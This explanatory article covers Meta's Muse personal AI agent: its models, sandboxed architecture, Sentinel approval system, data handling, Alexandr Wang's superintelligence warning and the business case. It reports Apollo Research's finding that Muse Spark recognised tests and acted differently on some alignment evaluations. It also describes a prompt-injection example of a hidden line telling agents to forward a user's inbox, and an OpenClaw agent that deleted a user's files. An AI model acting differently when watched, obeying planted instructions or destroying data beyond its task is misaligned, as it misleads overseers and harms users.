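# Alexandr Wang on Muse's weekly updates and international expansion, November 2026

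## What is Muse, and who runs it at Meta?

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It carries out tasks for its user across apps and websites. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, for adults only, and has since brought it to Britain and the European Union. In late November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that he and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, were focused on Muse, on shipping new features every week and on launching in new countries.

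Muse is Meta's personal AI agent. A chatbot can help its user word a reply to a colleague's email, while an agent can in theory read the email, work out a reply and send it, as Ortutay explained for the Associated Press in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Muse handles email, shopping and travel in this way, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Most people can use it free, while heavy users can pay $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

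### The agent and the models

Meta had been using the name Muse for a family of AI models for five months before the agent appeared. A model is the trained system that takes in text or images and produces an answer or a plan. The agent is a product built around such a model, with a computer, a memory and access to a person's accounts. The models have a second word in their names, as in Muse Spark and Muse Wonder, while the agent is just called Muse. Not everyone follows this convention. On 10 August, four weeks before the agent appeared, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a fairly small model that people can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) used "Muse" alone to refer to a model when it described Glimmer as "distilled from Muse".

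Muse Spark came first, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes it as a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering) that can use software tools and direct several agents at once. It came close to the leading models of the time without beating them overall. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, it scored 89.5% against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Kahn reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026). Meta conceded that the model still lagged in coding and in "long-horizon agentic systems", meaning long chains of actions with little supervision, which is roughly the work Muse now does.

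The updates targeted this gap. Muse Spark 1.1 reached public preview in July, with what Zuckerberg called "aggressive pricing" (Fortune, 2026). Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September, six days before the agent, and performed better on coding and agentic tasks. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, Wang tied its usability improvements directly to personal agents that work around the clock.

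Two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, came out on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) gives a reason why size should matter for an agent. Meta compared scores on the kinds of task it had targeted in the last stage of training with scores on tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict, which Meta attributes to the stronger base model. People ask a personal agent for many things that no training programme could list in advance, so generalising to new tasks matters more here than it would in a coding tool, for example.

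The family also includes a low-priced model, Muse Ember, which Meta released in November and updated on 8 December. Meta's *Muse Ember 1.1* (2026) reports that the update scored 40.8 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from an independent tester, at about 8 cents a task. The first version scored 36.1 at about 14 cents. Meta's developer site also lists models for images and for transcribing speech.

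At launch, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) named Muse Spark as the model behind Muse but gave no version number. The best guess is version 1.3, because it was less than a week old and Axios described the agent as built on Meta's latest generation of models. The announcement for the European Union on 7 December also named Muse Spark without a number, as GeekRadar noted in *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026). In October, Meta wrote that Muse Wonder would "soon power experiences" in Muse, for subscribers first, and would take on work that needs more intelligence. Meta plans to use it later to develop specialised models for everyone on Muse. The most likely arrangement is that Muse Spark handles most requests and Muse Wonder handles, or will handle, some of the harder ones for subscribers.

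Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the April version of Muse Spark recognised test scenarios as tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. Meta's follow-up found initial evidence that this awareness changed the model's behaviour on a small subset of alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model acts as its developers intend), Kahn reported, and Meta judged that this was no reason to hold the release. Later versions may differ. But if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how an agent running on it will behave in someone's inbox, and safety depends more on controls outside the model.

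### What happens when someone asks Muse to book a trip

A user might want three days in Lisbon in March for less than $900, on dates when their calendar is free. They can type that into the Muse app, the muse.ai website or a WhatsApp chat, as they would message a friend.

The request goes to a virtual machine, a computer that exists as software on Meta's servers and is reserved for that user. Meta's fullest technical account is *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), by Tarek Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs. It describes an isolated Linux computer with a browser and enough memory and storage to compile code. The user's files and logins stay there between conversations. XenoSpectrum's Japanese article *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) reports two virtual processors, about 8 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of storage. Those figures come from observation of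 a live machine, and other users' machines may differ. They don't indicate how capable Muse is, because the model itself can run elsewhere in Meta's cloud.

(The private computer is less unusual than Meta's launch material suggests. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work also comes with an 8-gigabyte machine, as Reece pointed out in *Muse’s mission* (2026), and the product idea owes a good deal to OpenClaw, an earlier agent that Meta's own staff had taken to.)

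Inside the machine, a program that Meta's engineers call Hatch sends the model the request and the data it needs. The model returns a plan, which for the Lisbon trip might be to read the calendar, look up flights for the free weekends, compare hotels and present an offer. Hatch then carries out the steps one by one, and the model revises the plan as results arrive.

Other models, which run outside Hatch's part of the machine, inspect what goes to the main model and what comes back. Among other things, they check for prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or email hoping an agent will treat it as an instruction. For example, a hotel page could contain a hidden line telling agents to forward the user's inbox. According to Sheasha, Meta designed the system on the assumption that the agent may already be under attack. Hatch therefore runs in a walled-off cell, and even full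 administrator rights inside it do not extend to the rest of the machine. Passwords stay outside the cell, where Muse can use them to log in but cannot see them.

Muse can read the calendar only through a connected app, an outside service that the user has let Muse read or act in. Meta supplies connectors for a number of these services, each with written instructions for using the service well. Muse can also write its own connector for a service that has a programming interface. If an airline has neither a connector nor a programming interface, Muse can open the airline's website in its browser and fill in the form.

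Every step that reaches outside the machine has to pass Sentinel, a separate system that Muse cannot override. Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Looking up flights would normally be allowed. Sending an email to the hotel would normally need approval, and the app would show the user the request itself, with details such as the recipient.

Meta requires the user to approve each purchase, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). If the user agrees, Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* explains that Link generates a single-use card number, so the seller never receives the real one. The user can view a log of what Muse has done and what it plans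 to do next.

### Read and write permissions

How often Sentinel interrupts depends largely on what the user has already permitted. Some services let a user grant Muse read access, which allows it to look at what is in an account, without write access, which allows it to change something there or send something out. With email, for example, a user can let Muse only read messages or let it send them too. Some permissions can be narrower still, covering a single task, a single transaction or a fixed period, Axios reported.

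Muse needs only read access to the calendar to find a free weekend for the Lisbon trip, but it needs write access to enter the flight times.

Muse asks the user about sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. Meta's executives told Axios that they did not make Sentinel ask about everything because people who have to approve every small step start approving by reflex, and the approvals then stop protecting them. Asking too little also carries risk. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac.

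The design still relies heavily on the user to notice mistakes. Sentinel checks whether an action falls within the permissions, but a booking for the wrong weekend can fall within them, so the user has to spot the wrong date on the approval screen. Sheasha says that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and claims only that the safeguards should make them rarer and less damaging. Meta also offers outsiders up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, which suggests that it does not consider prompt injection solved.

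### What Meta does with the data

Users control what Muse can reach by choosing which apps to connect. A separate setting, on by default, lets Meta train its models on their conversations. Users can turn it off in the settings, under "Data controls" and then "Help improve our AI models". GeekRadar, drawing on Meta's help pages, reports that turning it off also covers earlier conversations, for future development. Read literally, this keeps old conversations out of later training but does not undo past training.

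Meta says that, whatever the user chooses, it excludes interactions containing private messages, such as emails and Instagram direct messages, from training and keeps conversations and the contents of the virtual machine away from its advertising systems. Muse still sends some data out of the virtual machine so that the model can process requests, and some as telemetry, the technical reports that let engineers monitor a service. Opting out of training doesn't stop these transfers or prevent Muse from reading any inbox the user has connected.

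At launch, Meta promised a stronger protection, a Confidential VM, for "later this year". A key held only by the user would encrypt the whole machine, including conversations, so that Meta could not look inside. The launch post does not explain how a model on Meta's servers would work on conversations that Meta cannot read, which looks like the hard part. GeekRadar's article of 7 December links the training switch to the "standard" secure machine, which may imply a second kind, but it doesn't report the release of one, so the confidential version was apparently still unavailable then.

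### Wang and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Muse and the models come from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that Wang leads. The lab grew out of the failure of Llama 4, Meta's previous generation of models, which it released in April 2025 to poor reviews. Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions to raise the benchmark scores. Zuckerberg began messaging people for advice, including Wang, who had dropped out of MIT and cofounded Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. They spoke for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place, as Witman recounted in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026). Zuckerberg remembers the memo's first two principles as having a small team of exceptional people and being willing to start from scratch.

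In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, and Wang, Scale's chief executive, left to become Meta's first chief AI officer. He and Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from rival labs, with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. The new team spent nine months rebuilding how Meta makes models, and Muse Spark was the first result.

Wang runs only part of Meta's AI work. In March 2026 the company set up a second organisation, for applied AI engineering, under Maher Saba, a vice-president who reports to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. According to an internal memo, its job was to build "the data engine" that helps Meta's models improve faster. Kahn wrote that many observers saw the move as a hedge by Zuckerberg to keep product work going while Wang pursued longer-term research. Six months later, Wang's own division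 launched Muse, a consumer product.

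## What did Alexandr Wang say in late November 2026?

The account of Wang's late-November remark about Muse, weekly features and new countries is a paraphrase. His exact words, the day, the setting and what prompted the remark are unconfirmed. News of Meta's plans for MTIA, its family of in-house AI chips, appeared alongside the Muse news, but nothing in the paraphrase suggests that Wang linked the two.

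Without Wang's exact words, it is unclear whether he promised new features every week or only said that Meta was focused on shipping them. The date of his statement is also missing, so it is unclear which launch came first after it. Muse reached Britain on 24 November. If Wang spoke before then, Britain was probably one of the new countries he had in mind, and Meta launched there within days. If he spoke afterwards, the first launch to follow was in the European Union on 7 December.

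### What the remark commits Meta to

The part about leadership's attention describes the present, but outsiders can barely check it because they can't see how Wang and Zuckerberg spend their days. The two men's public behavior fits the claim. Shortly before the launch, Wang told Axios that Zuckerberg had talked about personal agents on earnings calls. On 11 October the podcaster David Senra released a 72-minute interview with Wang about Muse's origins, according to DoNews' *汪滔交底：Muse是玩龙虾玩出来的* (2026). A day later Wang and Zuckerberg discussed Meta's AI work for more than two hours on another podcast, Cheeky Pint, starting with what people were using Muse for. The title of CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), from later that month, describes the same priority.

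So this claim was hardly new by late November. It would look doubtful if, for example, Meta moved many of Muse's engineers or much of its computing power to another project. It can be true even if the two men also think about other things, as Wang plainly did.

The paraphrase of Wang's remark could mean that Meta already adds features to Muse every week or that it promises to. Either way, it is unclear what counts as a "feature". The partnerships Wang promoted in September, which connect Muse to Shopify, PayPal, Expedia and Instacart, could count as four features, as one, or as none because Muse could already use connected apps. Many companies update their apps about once a week, so the claim means very little if bug fixes count.

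A fair test would be whether Muse let users do something new each calendar week. Fixes would not count, and neither would launches in new countries, which Wang mentioned separately. A staged rollout would count once, in the week when the first users got the feature. Passing every week would not show that the features were useful or worked well.

The part about new countries is closest to a promise, since those launches had not yet happened. It's also very easy to keep, because the remark as paraphrased included no country names or deadline, and the European Union alone has 27 member states. Under a stricter reading, Wang would keep it only if people in a new country could sign up and get roughly the same agent as Americans.

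### Promoting Muse on X

Wang also promotes Muse heavily on X. He posted more than 300 times in about the first two weeks after the launch, nearly always about Muse, according to 凤凰网's *Meta首席AI官连发300条推文，为Muse造势并嘲讽对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. More than 100 of those posts came within five days. His posts typically drew at least tens of thousands of views each.

Most of the posts were memes. Many featured Muse's mascot, a plush toy that looks a bit like a smiling sloth, in jokes about the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic failing to hold hands and about a documentary on Elizabeth Holmes. Others mocked competitors. Wang called Instinct, an invitation-only personal agent popular with Silicon Valley investors, "Insect", and made fun of the Anthropic and OpenAI logos for resembling a body part. Nick Braund, who founded a public relations agency, told Business Insider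 that the approach felt like the opposite of public relations and that Wang was trying to get Muse into meme culture by staying as far as possible from corporate language. Wang says he writes the posts himself, without a social media team. He posted nothing over the same period on Threads, Meta's competitor to X.

Wang also shared praise for Muse, some of it from people with a stake in the product, such as Patrick Collison, the chief executive of Stripe, whose Link wallet Muse uses to make payments. He shared praise from ordinary users too, especially those who said Muse had saved them money. Business Insider's Katie Notopoulos tried the agent and found it useful, although it failed to finish some tasks.

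In September, Wang dared users to save $1,000 with Muse. Dina (2026), in *Meta’s AI chief wants Muse to make you $1,000*, pointed out that many of the replies came from Meta staff and that nobody had independently checked the savings. The replies are poor evidence of what a typical user saves.

Later that month Wang published an essay, quite different in tone, on why he was building Muse. He begins by observing that most people never say what they want, such as to open a bakery or get over social anxiety. 赵 summarises the rest in *Meta AI主管Alexandr Wang：为何我要做Muse*. Wang argues that a few fanatics who somehow turned their desires into reality have shaped the world, and that Muse should let each of the world's eight billion people exercise their own agency. He says Muse can start from half a sentence, then make a plan, send the emails, look for the money and clear obstacles. Reece found the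 essay "almost shockingly personal and new" next to Meta's usual talk of connecting people.

Wang's November remark could still be true, but he had spent weeks picking out Muse's successes to present publicly, so a dated list of releases is much better evidence of weekly updates than his word.

### The warning of 22 November

In a far more sombre post on Sunday 22 November, Wang wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that how humanity acted over the next year would matter greatly for the world that followed. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best humans in virtually every field.

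A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, prompted Wang's post. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language the proof is written in and its mathematical library, had certified it the day before Wang posted, but press coverage of his post still treated it as unchecked.

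The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) gives the fuller account of Wang's argument. He reasoned that if AI can help solve a problem this hard, its main limits elsewhere are specialised knowledge, technical infrastructure and the need to run experiments. He said AI could soon do AI research by itself and become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself. It could then speed up work in biology, weapons and economics beyond what people can keep up with.

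The step from mathematics to AI research is the most doubtful. A computer can check a proof cheaply, but researchers have to try out a new way of training a model, sometimes at great expense. Wang seems to accept this, since he lists experimentation among the constraints. The disagreement would then be about how long experimentation slows research down.

Wang found it hard to imagine humans keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems repeatedly make themselves more capable without limits, or over a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". These doubts were more specific than some of the headlines, and they don't imply that humans are bound to lose control of every advanced system.

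Wang rejected the view in the AI industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that only safety remains to be solved, calling it "lazy thinking." *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as writing, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wanted companies to act in "meaningfully" different ways from the default path and to build technology that gives all humans more agency. Neither account specifies which actions he meant or reports that he asked for a pause.

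Others did ask for one. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wondered how many more engineers and scientists at the leading AI companies would have to warn the public before Congress regulated the industry. She called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, said that the time to change course was now, and the commentator Megyn Kelly wanted an "all-hands-on-deck reaction". The journalist Jemele Hill compared the moment to the scene in a disaster film where a scientist warns of a meteor and everyone carries on writing grocery lists. (Giella also lists Elon Musk among the reactions, but the post she quotes is about a SpaceX landing.)

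In the exchange most relevant to Muse, Jon Favreau, a podcaster and former speechwriter for President Obama, urged elected officials to do everything possible to stop the leading labs from handing control of humanity to machines. Wang replied that Favreau's warning was not unique and that outcome was not inevitable. He said he was proud of the safety work he and Zuckerberg had done, and that Meta had "rigorous processes" to make every step safe. He also said Zuckerberg had called on all labs, including Meta, to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people and customers rather than to recursive self-improvement.

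### Do the two statements conflict?

Neither Giella nor The Express Tribune connects the warning to Muse's features or its expansion. Both articles appeared on 23 November, possibly before Wang made the other remark. The reply to Favreau is the closest link, because running an agent for millions of people is one way to use computing power to serve customers. But Wang does not mention Muse in the passages Giella quotes.

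One argument that the statements conflict is that someone who thinks the next year will be critical might be expected to slow down, or at least not to advertise weekly updates, which can leave only days to test a new feature. Meta's record on this is mixed. In September Zuckerberg said Meta had held Muse back for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). According to DoNews, The New York Times reported in October that he had personally pushed the launch through while Muse still had security problems. Both can be true, since Meta could have delayed Muse for months and still released it too early.

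Muse also gives Meta a commercial reason to build stronger general models, since the Muse Wonder results suggest that stronger models make better agents. The same models could be better at AI research.

A critic could go further and say that using a personal agent is itself a small handover. Each time people connect another account or approve a wider permission, they let software do and decide a bit more of what they used to handle themselves. If millions of people do this, the result could be something like the outcome Wang says nobody should accept, even without superintelligence.

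However, the warning and the remark are mostly about different things. Wang was worried about AI that improves itself without limits and about systems enormously more capable than people. Letting Muse order groceries from another shop or opening it to users in Britain brings neither closer. Muse also asks for approval before sensitive actions, and users can withdraw its access, so using it is delegation rather than a handover because the person can take the task back.

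Wang's writing supports this reading. In his September essay, he presented Muse as a way to give everybody more agency, and in his November post he named greater agency for all humans as the goal. Zuckerberg made a related case in an August essay, where he called extreme concentration of power "inherently problematic" and proposed delivering superintelligence to everyone. On this view, Muse is the alternative to the handover, and getting it to more people quickly is part of the plan. The position is coherent, but it is also very convenient for a company selling an agent.

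Wang's warning arguably conflicts more sharply with Zuckerberg's position in September. Business Times reported that Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that AI companies already have strong commercial and legal incentives to make their systems safe. If those incentives were enough, it is hard to see why the industry would need to leave its default path. Perhaps Wang thinks Meta has already left it by putting products for ordinary people ahead of self-improving AI.

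The two statements are compatible on new features and new countries. It is harder to say what Meta does with the rest of its computing power. As Wang relayed it, Zuckerberg called for a "vast majority" of computing power to go to serving people. The call included no figure and did not describe what Meta was already doing. By October, Meta's AI infrastructure was drawing more than five gigawatts of electrical power. If Meta used nine-tenths of that to serve people, it would satisfy most readings of "vast majority" and still have half a gigawatt for the self-improving AI that Wang warned about.

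## Why is Meta's leadership concentrating on Muse?

Muse could earn Meta a large income outside advertising, and it gives the company a use for the models it has spent so much on. Millions of people signed up within weeks, which makes that income more plausible. But Muse is expensive to run, and Meta's profits from it are still only forecast.

Zuckerberg and Wang needed a success. In late 2025 they discussed spending "$100 billion or $200 billion" before they had seen the new models. Witman reported that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, took Wang aside several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii and told him that the model had to work, because failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Zuckerberg had already made one bet that went badly. Reality Labs, the division for virtual reality and wearables, has lost more than $85 billion since 2021, according to *Meta Bets Its Future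 on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of a Platformer article.

At Meta's annual Connect conference on 23 September, Zuckerberg admitted that he had expected virtual reality to reach the mass market before AI did. *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called Muse the "centerpiece" of the company's vision.

### Downloads, accounts and daily users

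A widely repeated comparison of Muse with ChatGPT probably uses a worldwide download figure for Muse and a US and Canada figure for ChatGPT. 赵, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, gives 2.8 million downloads for Muse in its first 12 days in the US and Canada, against 1.3 million for ChatGPT's app at the same stage. 钛媒体's *Meta已经想清楚Muse靠什么赚钱* (2026) attributes the 2.8 million to a different firm, Apptopia, and describes it as a worldwide total. On Apple devices in the US and Canada, Apptopia counted 1.8 million downloads for Muse and 1.3 million for ChatGPT.

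So Muse was ahead by a bit under 40%, not by more than double. Meta also helped by promoting it on Instagram and Facebook, giving away extra usage and running a national television campaign. ChatGPT had been a website for about six months before its iPhone app appeared in 2023, so many of its users were in no hurry to install the app. Muse had passed 3.4 million downloads by 25 September.

Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Some people install the app and never set it up, while others use Muse through its website or WhatsApp without downloading anything. Meta counts accounts. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up by 21 October. By 9 November, the number had passed 11 million, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026).

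Growth in those two countries seems to have slowed. The first 10 million accounts took six weeks, or about 230,000 a day. Both totals are rounded, but Meta can't have added many more than 100,000 a day over the next 19 days. Most apps slow down after a big launch, and slower growth gives Meta a good reason to look for users in new countries.

Zuckerberg said on the 21 October earnings call that about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it on any given day, which would be roughly 2.5 million people. The Information had earlier put first-week usage at just over 500,000.

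Zuckerberg said on the call that Muse's retention, the share of people who keep coming back, was "more than twice the level that Threads started at". An abridged translation of the call, 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), shows that he was talking about retention. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, places the quote straight after the 10 million figure, where it is easy to misread as a comparison of sign-ups. Zuckerberg can't have meant sign-ups, because Threads reached 100 million users in five days, far more than Muse has attracted.

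### How much did Muse lift the share price?

Meta's market value rose by about $234 billion over five trading days in late September, according to 赵. On 24 September the shares gained 4.5% and reached their highest price in nearly a year. They fell 3.3% the next day, to $751.66, but were still heading for their best month since July 2013. 钛媒体 attributed the gains to Muse.

The timing supports this, because Muse had reached the top of the US iPhone chart on 18 September. But Meta also announced new glasses, a wearable device and a batch of retail partnerships at Connect, which makes it impossible to isolate Muse's effect on the share price. The $234 billion works out at about $84,000 for each of the 2.8 million downloads, so investors were paying for what they hoped Muse would become.

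Adam Khoo, a technology investor, argued on X that spending $5 billion to hire Wang no longer looked crazy, because the new product had added about $200 billion to Meta's value. His argument holds only if the gain lasts. Veiga reported that by 21 October the shares were up only 5.7% for the year. Since September was a record month, the shares must have lost value over the other months combined.

The shares rose again that evening, after Meta published its third-quarter results. Veiga reports a 2.9% rise in after-hours trading, while Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports more than 5%, presumably measured at a different time. Gerut attributes the rise to both revenue growth and the progress of Meta's AI tools. Muse probably accounts for a good part of the September rise and a smaller part of the October one.

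### How Muse is meant to make money

The free tier and the paid plans are only part of the business model. On the October call, Zuckerberg said that businesses will also pay Meta a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and that companies can subscribe to use Muse for work.

Meta measures usage in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The free allowance is about 100 million tokens a week, according to 钛媒体, and Meta expects most people to stay within it. The $20 plan provides 500 million a week and the $100 plan 3 billion. These plans cost $16 and $80 on the website, probably because Apple takes a commission on subscriptions sold through its App Store. The allowances are far more than a chatbot would need, but an agent uses tokens much faster because it may have to reread web pages and its own notes at every step of a task.

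The size of the transaction fee is unknown. If merchants paid 2%, for example, and the average purchase were $200, close to the figure Zuckerberg gave, Meta would earn $4 per purchase.

The cost of serving a user is also unknown, but the web plan's price allows a rough estimate. The plan costs $16 a month and includes five times the free allowance. At that rate, a free user who uses the whole allowance would cost $3.20 a month, or about $38 a year, which ten purchases a year would cover.

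However, only slightly more than a quarter of Muse's users shop with it, according to 东方财富网. If the other users cost as much to serve, each shopper's purchases have to cover about four people. That takes roughly 38 purchases a year at $200 each, or one about every ten days, and very few people spend that much online through one app. The cost of serving users could be well below this estimate, because many free users won't come near their limit, or well above it, because Meta may be selling its plans below cost.

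Zuckerberg's answer to the cost problem is efficiency. He expects that within a year Meta will get more than ten times as much out of the computing power Muse uses. In the illustration, a tenfold improvement would reduce the purchases required from each shopper to about four a year, which seems quite achievable. That would matter far more than charging a fee of 3% instead of 2%. Zuckerberg thinks Muse could be highly profitable within a few years if such gains continue. *Meta's Muse AI*, by Sunny K S, links Zuckerberg's wish to introduce fees and subscriptions sooner to the cost of running the agent.

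Zuckerberg wants Muse to do much more than break even. He said that Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American who uses its apps, and that he expects Muse to reach a higher level. At a 2% fee, a person would have to buy $15,000 worth of goods and travel through Muse each year to generate $300, so fees alone are unlikely to meet that target. But the translation of the call suggests that the target may include what Muse's users generate across all of Meta's apps, including advertising, which would make it much less ambitious.

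Gartner, a research company, forecasts that AI agents will complete a fifth of all e-commerce transactions by 2030, Ingham reported. That forecast is for the whole market and doesn't show how much of it Muse will win or what merchants will agree to pay.

### Why a consumer agent?

The obvious alternative to Muse was a coding agent. Businesses already pay for coding agents, and Zuckerberg described coding tools and other services for companies as high-margin. Muse, by contrast, uses huge amounts of computing power, and most of its users pay nothing.

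Part of his case, which he also made in his August essay, is that everyone should have the technology. At Connect he added that "the highest purpose of superintelligence is creation and invention — not automation". Wang made the more practical point that having an agent had been a "sign of someone who is completely AI-pilled", meaning an enthusiast, and that Muse would make agents accessible to everybody else. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, agreed that most earlier uses of agents had not been designed for ordinary people.

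Zuckerberg also made a commercial argument on the October call. He wants a network of billions of agents that deal with each other and with businesses, because each agent can do more when there are others to work with. That makes early growth valuable even if Meta loses money on it. Meta is unusually well placed to grow quickly because 3.64 billion people use its apps every day and its agent already works inside WhatsApp, advantages that a company selling tools to programmers lacks.

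The choice also affected the models. Zuckerberg said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that Meta trains its models from end to end to be good personal agents, which requires a particular mix of skills. Wang had focused from the beginning on the models' ability to understand images and video because people rely on it so much in Meta's products. Zuckerberg called the company's stock of images and video "very helpful" when asked whether it gave Meta an advantage.

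He doesn't treat coding as a separate field, though. Zuckerberg has cameras in his gym, and Muse watches him practise mixed martial arts and gives him feedback between rounds. To do this, it writes its own software to pull still frames from the video and analyse them within a one-minute break. Early versions took 30 seconds, and he kept telling it to go faster. He expects everyone will soon be "writing tons of code" in this way without knowing it. If he is right, a consumer agent needs to be good at programming too.

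Meta's leadership has put consumers first but still pursues business customers, with coding as a second line of business. It sells a coding product called Muse Code and has set up a platform for companies, led by CJ Desai. Zuckerberg reasons that training a model is a fixed cost, so once the model exists, Meta should sell as much high-margin use of it as possible.

Meta may also have chosen that order because a coding agent would have competed with rivals where the company was weakest. In April, it conceded that Muse Spark lagged in coding.

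### Amazon's block

Shopping is the most common use of Muse, but the agent can't use Amazon, the biggest online shop in the US. Amazon asked Meta to remove its site from Muse entirely, then blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency. Bishop (2026) reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* on 21 September, less than two weeks after the launch.

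Meta had refused to stop people using Muse on Amazon, according to *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026). Customers who try to use it there now see an automatic message about access by an unauthorised agent. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

Amazon's security argument has some merit, because software logged in to a customer's account can see past orders and addresses and could buy the wrong thing. But Amazon also has a lot to lose commercially. A person who browses the site sees its recommendations and advertisements, while an agent can go straight to one product and leave. Bishop describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who controls the shopping experience and the customer relationship.

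Amazon's block is a bigger problem for Meta than the lost sales because it shows that a large merchant can refuse, and the business model depends on merchants' consent. Muse can fill in the forms on a shop's website even if the owner has never heard of it, but a shop that has agreed to nothing has no reason to pay Meta a fee.

In response, Meta's longer-term plan is to give merchants a system they might accept. Li said Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard that lets a customer's agent deal securely with a business's agent. She expects agents to stop navigating websites as people do. The retailers Meta named at Connect included Walmart, Best Buy, Sephora and Gap, and it planned similar deals in Britain.

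Li conceded that adoption "will likely be uneven" because some businesses are wary of giving up their customer relationships. She thinks more will join once it is clear that agents can operate safely. That may well be true of smaller shops, which need new customers more than Amazon does, but they would still be taking a risk. Osmonbekov points out that Meta would gain influence over which sellers people discover and where they spend their money. A fee would also give Meta a reason to favour the shops that pay it.

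### The $1,000 challenge

In September, Wang challenged users to see whether Muse could "make you $1000", which gave them a simple reason to try the agent. The best-known reply came from Joseph Devoy, a startup founder, who said Muse had found him car insurance for $3,500 a year less than he was paying. Muse reportedly bought the new policy and cancelled the old one in about five minutes.

Dina collected several others. Nick Prince, a product manager at Coinbase, said Muse had saved him $1,250 at a car dealership by steering him away from extras and a large fee. Another user recovered a year of payments for a book subscription his wife had forgotten to cancel, and someone else found an unused $200 gift card.

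An agent could plausibly do all of these things, and some of them would pay for a subscription many times over. But these are selected successes that haven't been checked. The cheaper insurance policy, for example, may cover less, and the customer might not find out until they make a claim.

A fair test would follow a random group of users for some months, subtract any subscription fees and count the people who saved nothing or lost money. Meta would be well placed to run one.

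The savings also fit poorly with Meta's business model, because Meta earns its fee when people buy things and gets nothing when they cancel a subscription or recover a refund. The savings might still keep people on Muse until they want to buy something, and could persuade some of them to pay for a plan.

### Meta is still an advertising company

Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, of which $63.1 billion, or nearly 98%, came from advertising. Muse had been available for only the last three weeks of the quarter, so nobody could expect it to add noticeably to revenue yet. In the earlier illustration, if 11 million users generated just enough fees to cover their costs, Meta would collect about $420 million a year, which its advertising earns in about 15 hours.

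Zuckerberg does not dispute this. He replies that cash from the main business lets Meta expand Muse first and earn from it later, which makes Meta better suited to the strategy than its competitors. The main business is certainly strong enough for Meta to wait a while. But spending on computing pushed free cash flow to minus $2.1 billion in the quarter, so advertising no longer covers everything Meta wants to build. According to 东方财富网, Meta's AI business may start to add revenue in 2027, with large-scale commercial success taking longer.

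Muse may also help Meta's advertising business. At launch, Meta said it kept conversations with Muse out of its advertising systems. On the October call, Zuckerberg described an option to connect Muse to Meta's other apps, which would help personalise the content and advertisements users see there. An agent with information about what someone plans to buy next month would be very valuable for that purpose. If many people turn the option on, Muse could make Meta a lot of money without making it much less dependent on advertisers.

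## Has Muse gained new features every week?

Muse gained a new feature in at least three of the 12 weeks between its launch week and early December 2026. The number is probably higher, because small additions rarely make the news, but there is no confirmation that Meta added one every week.

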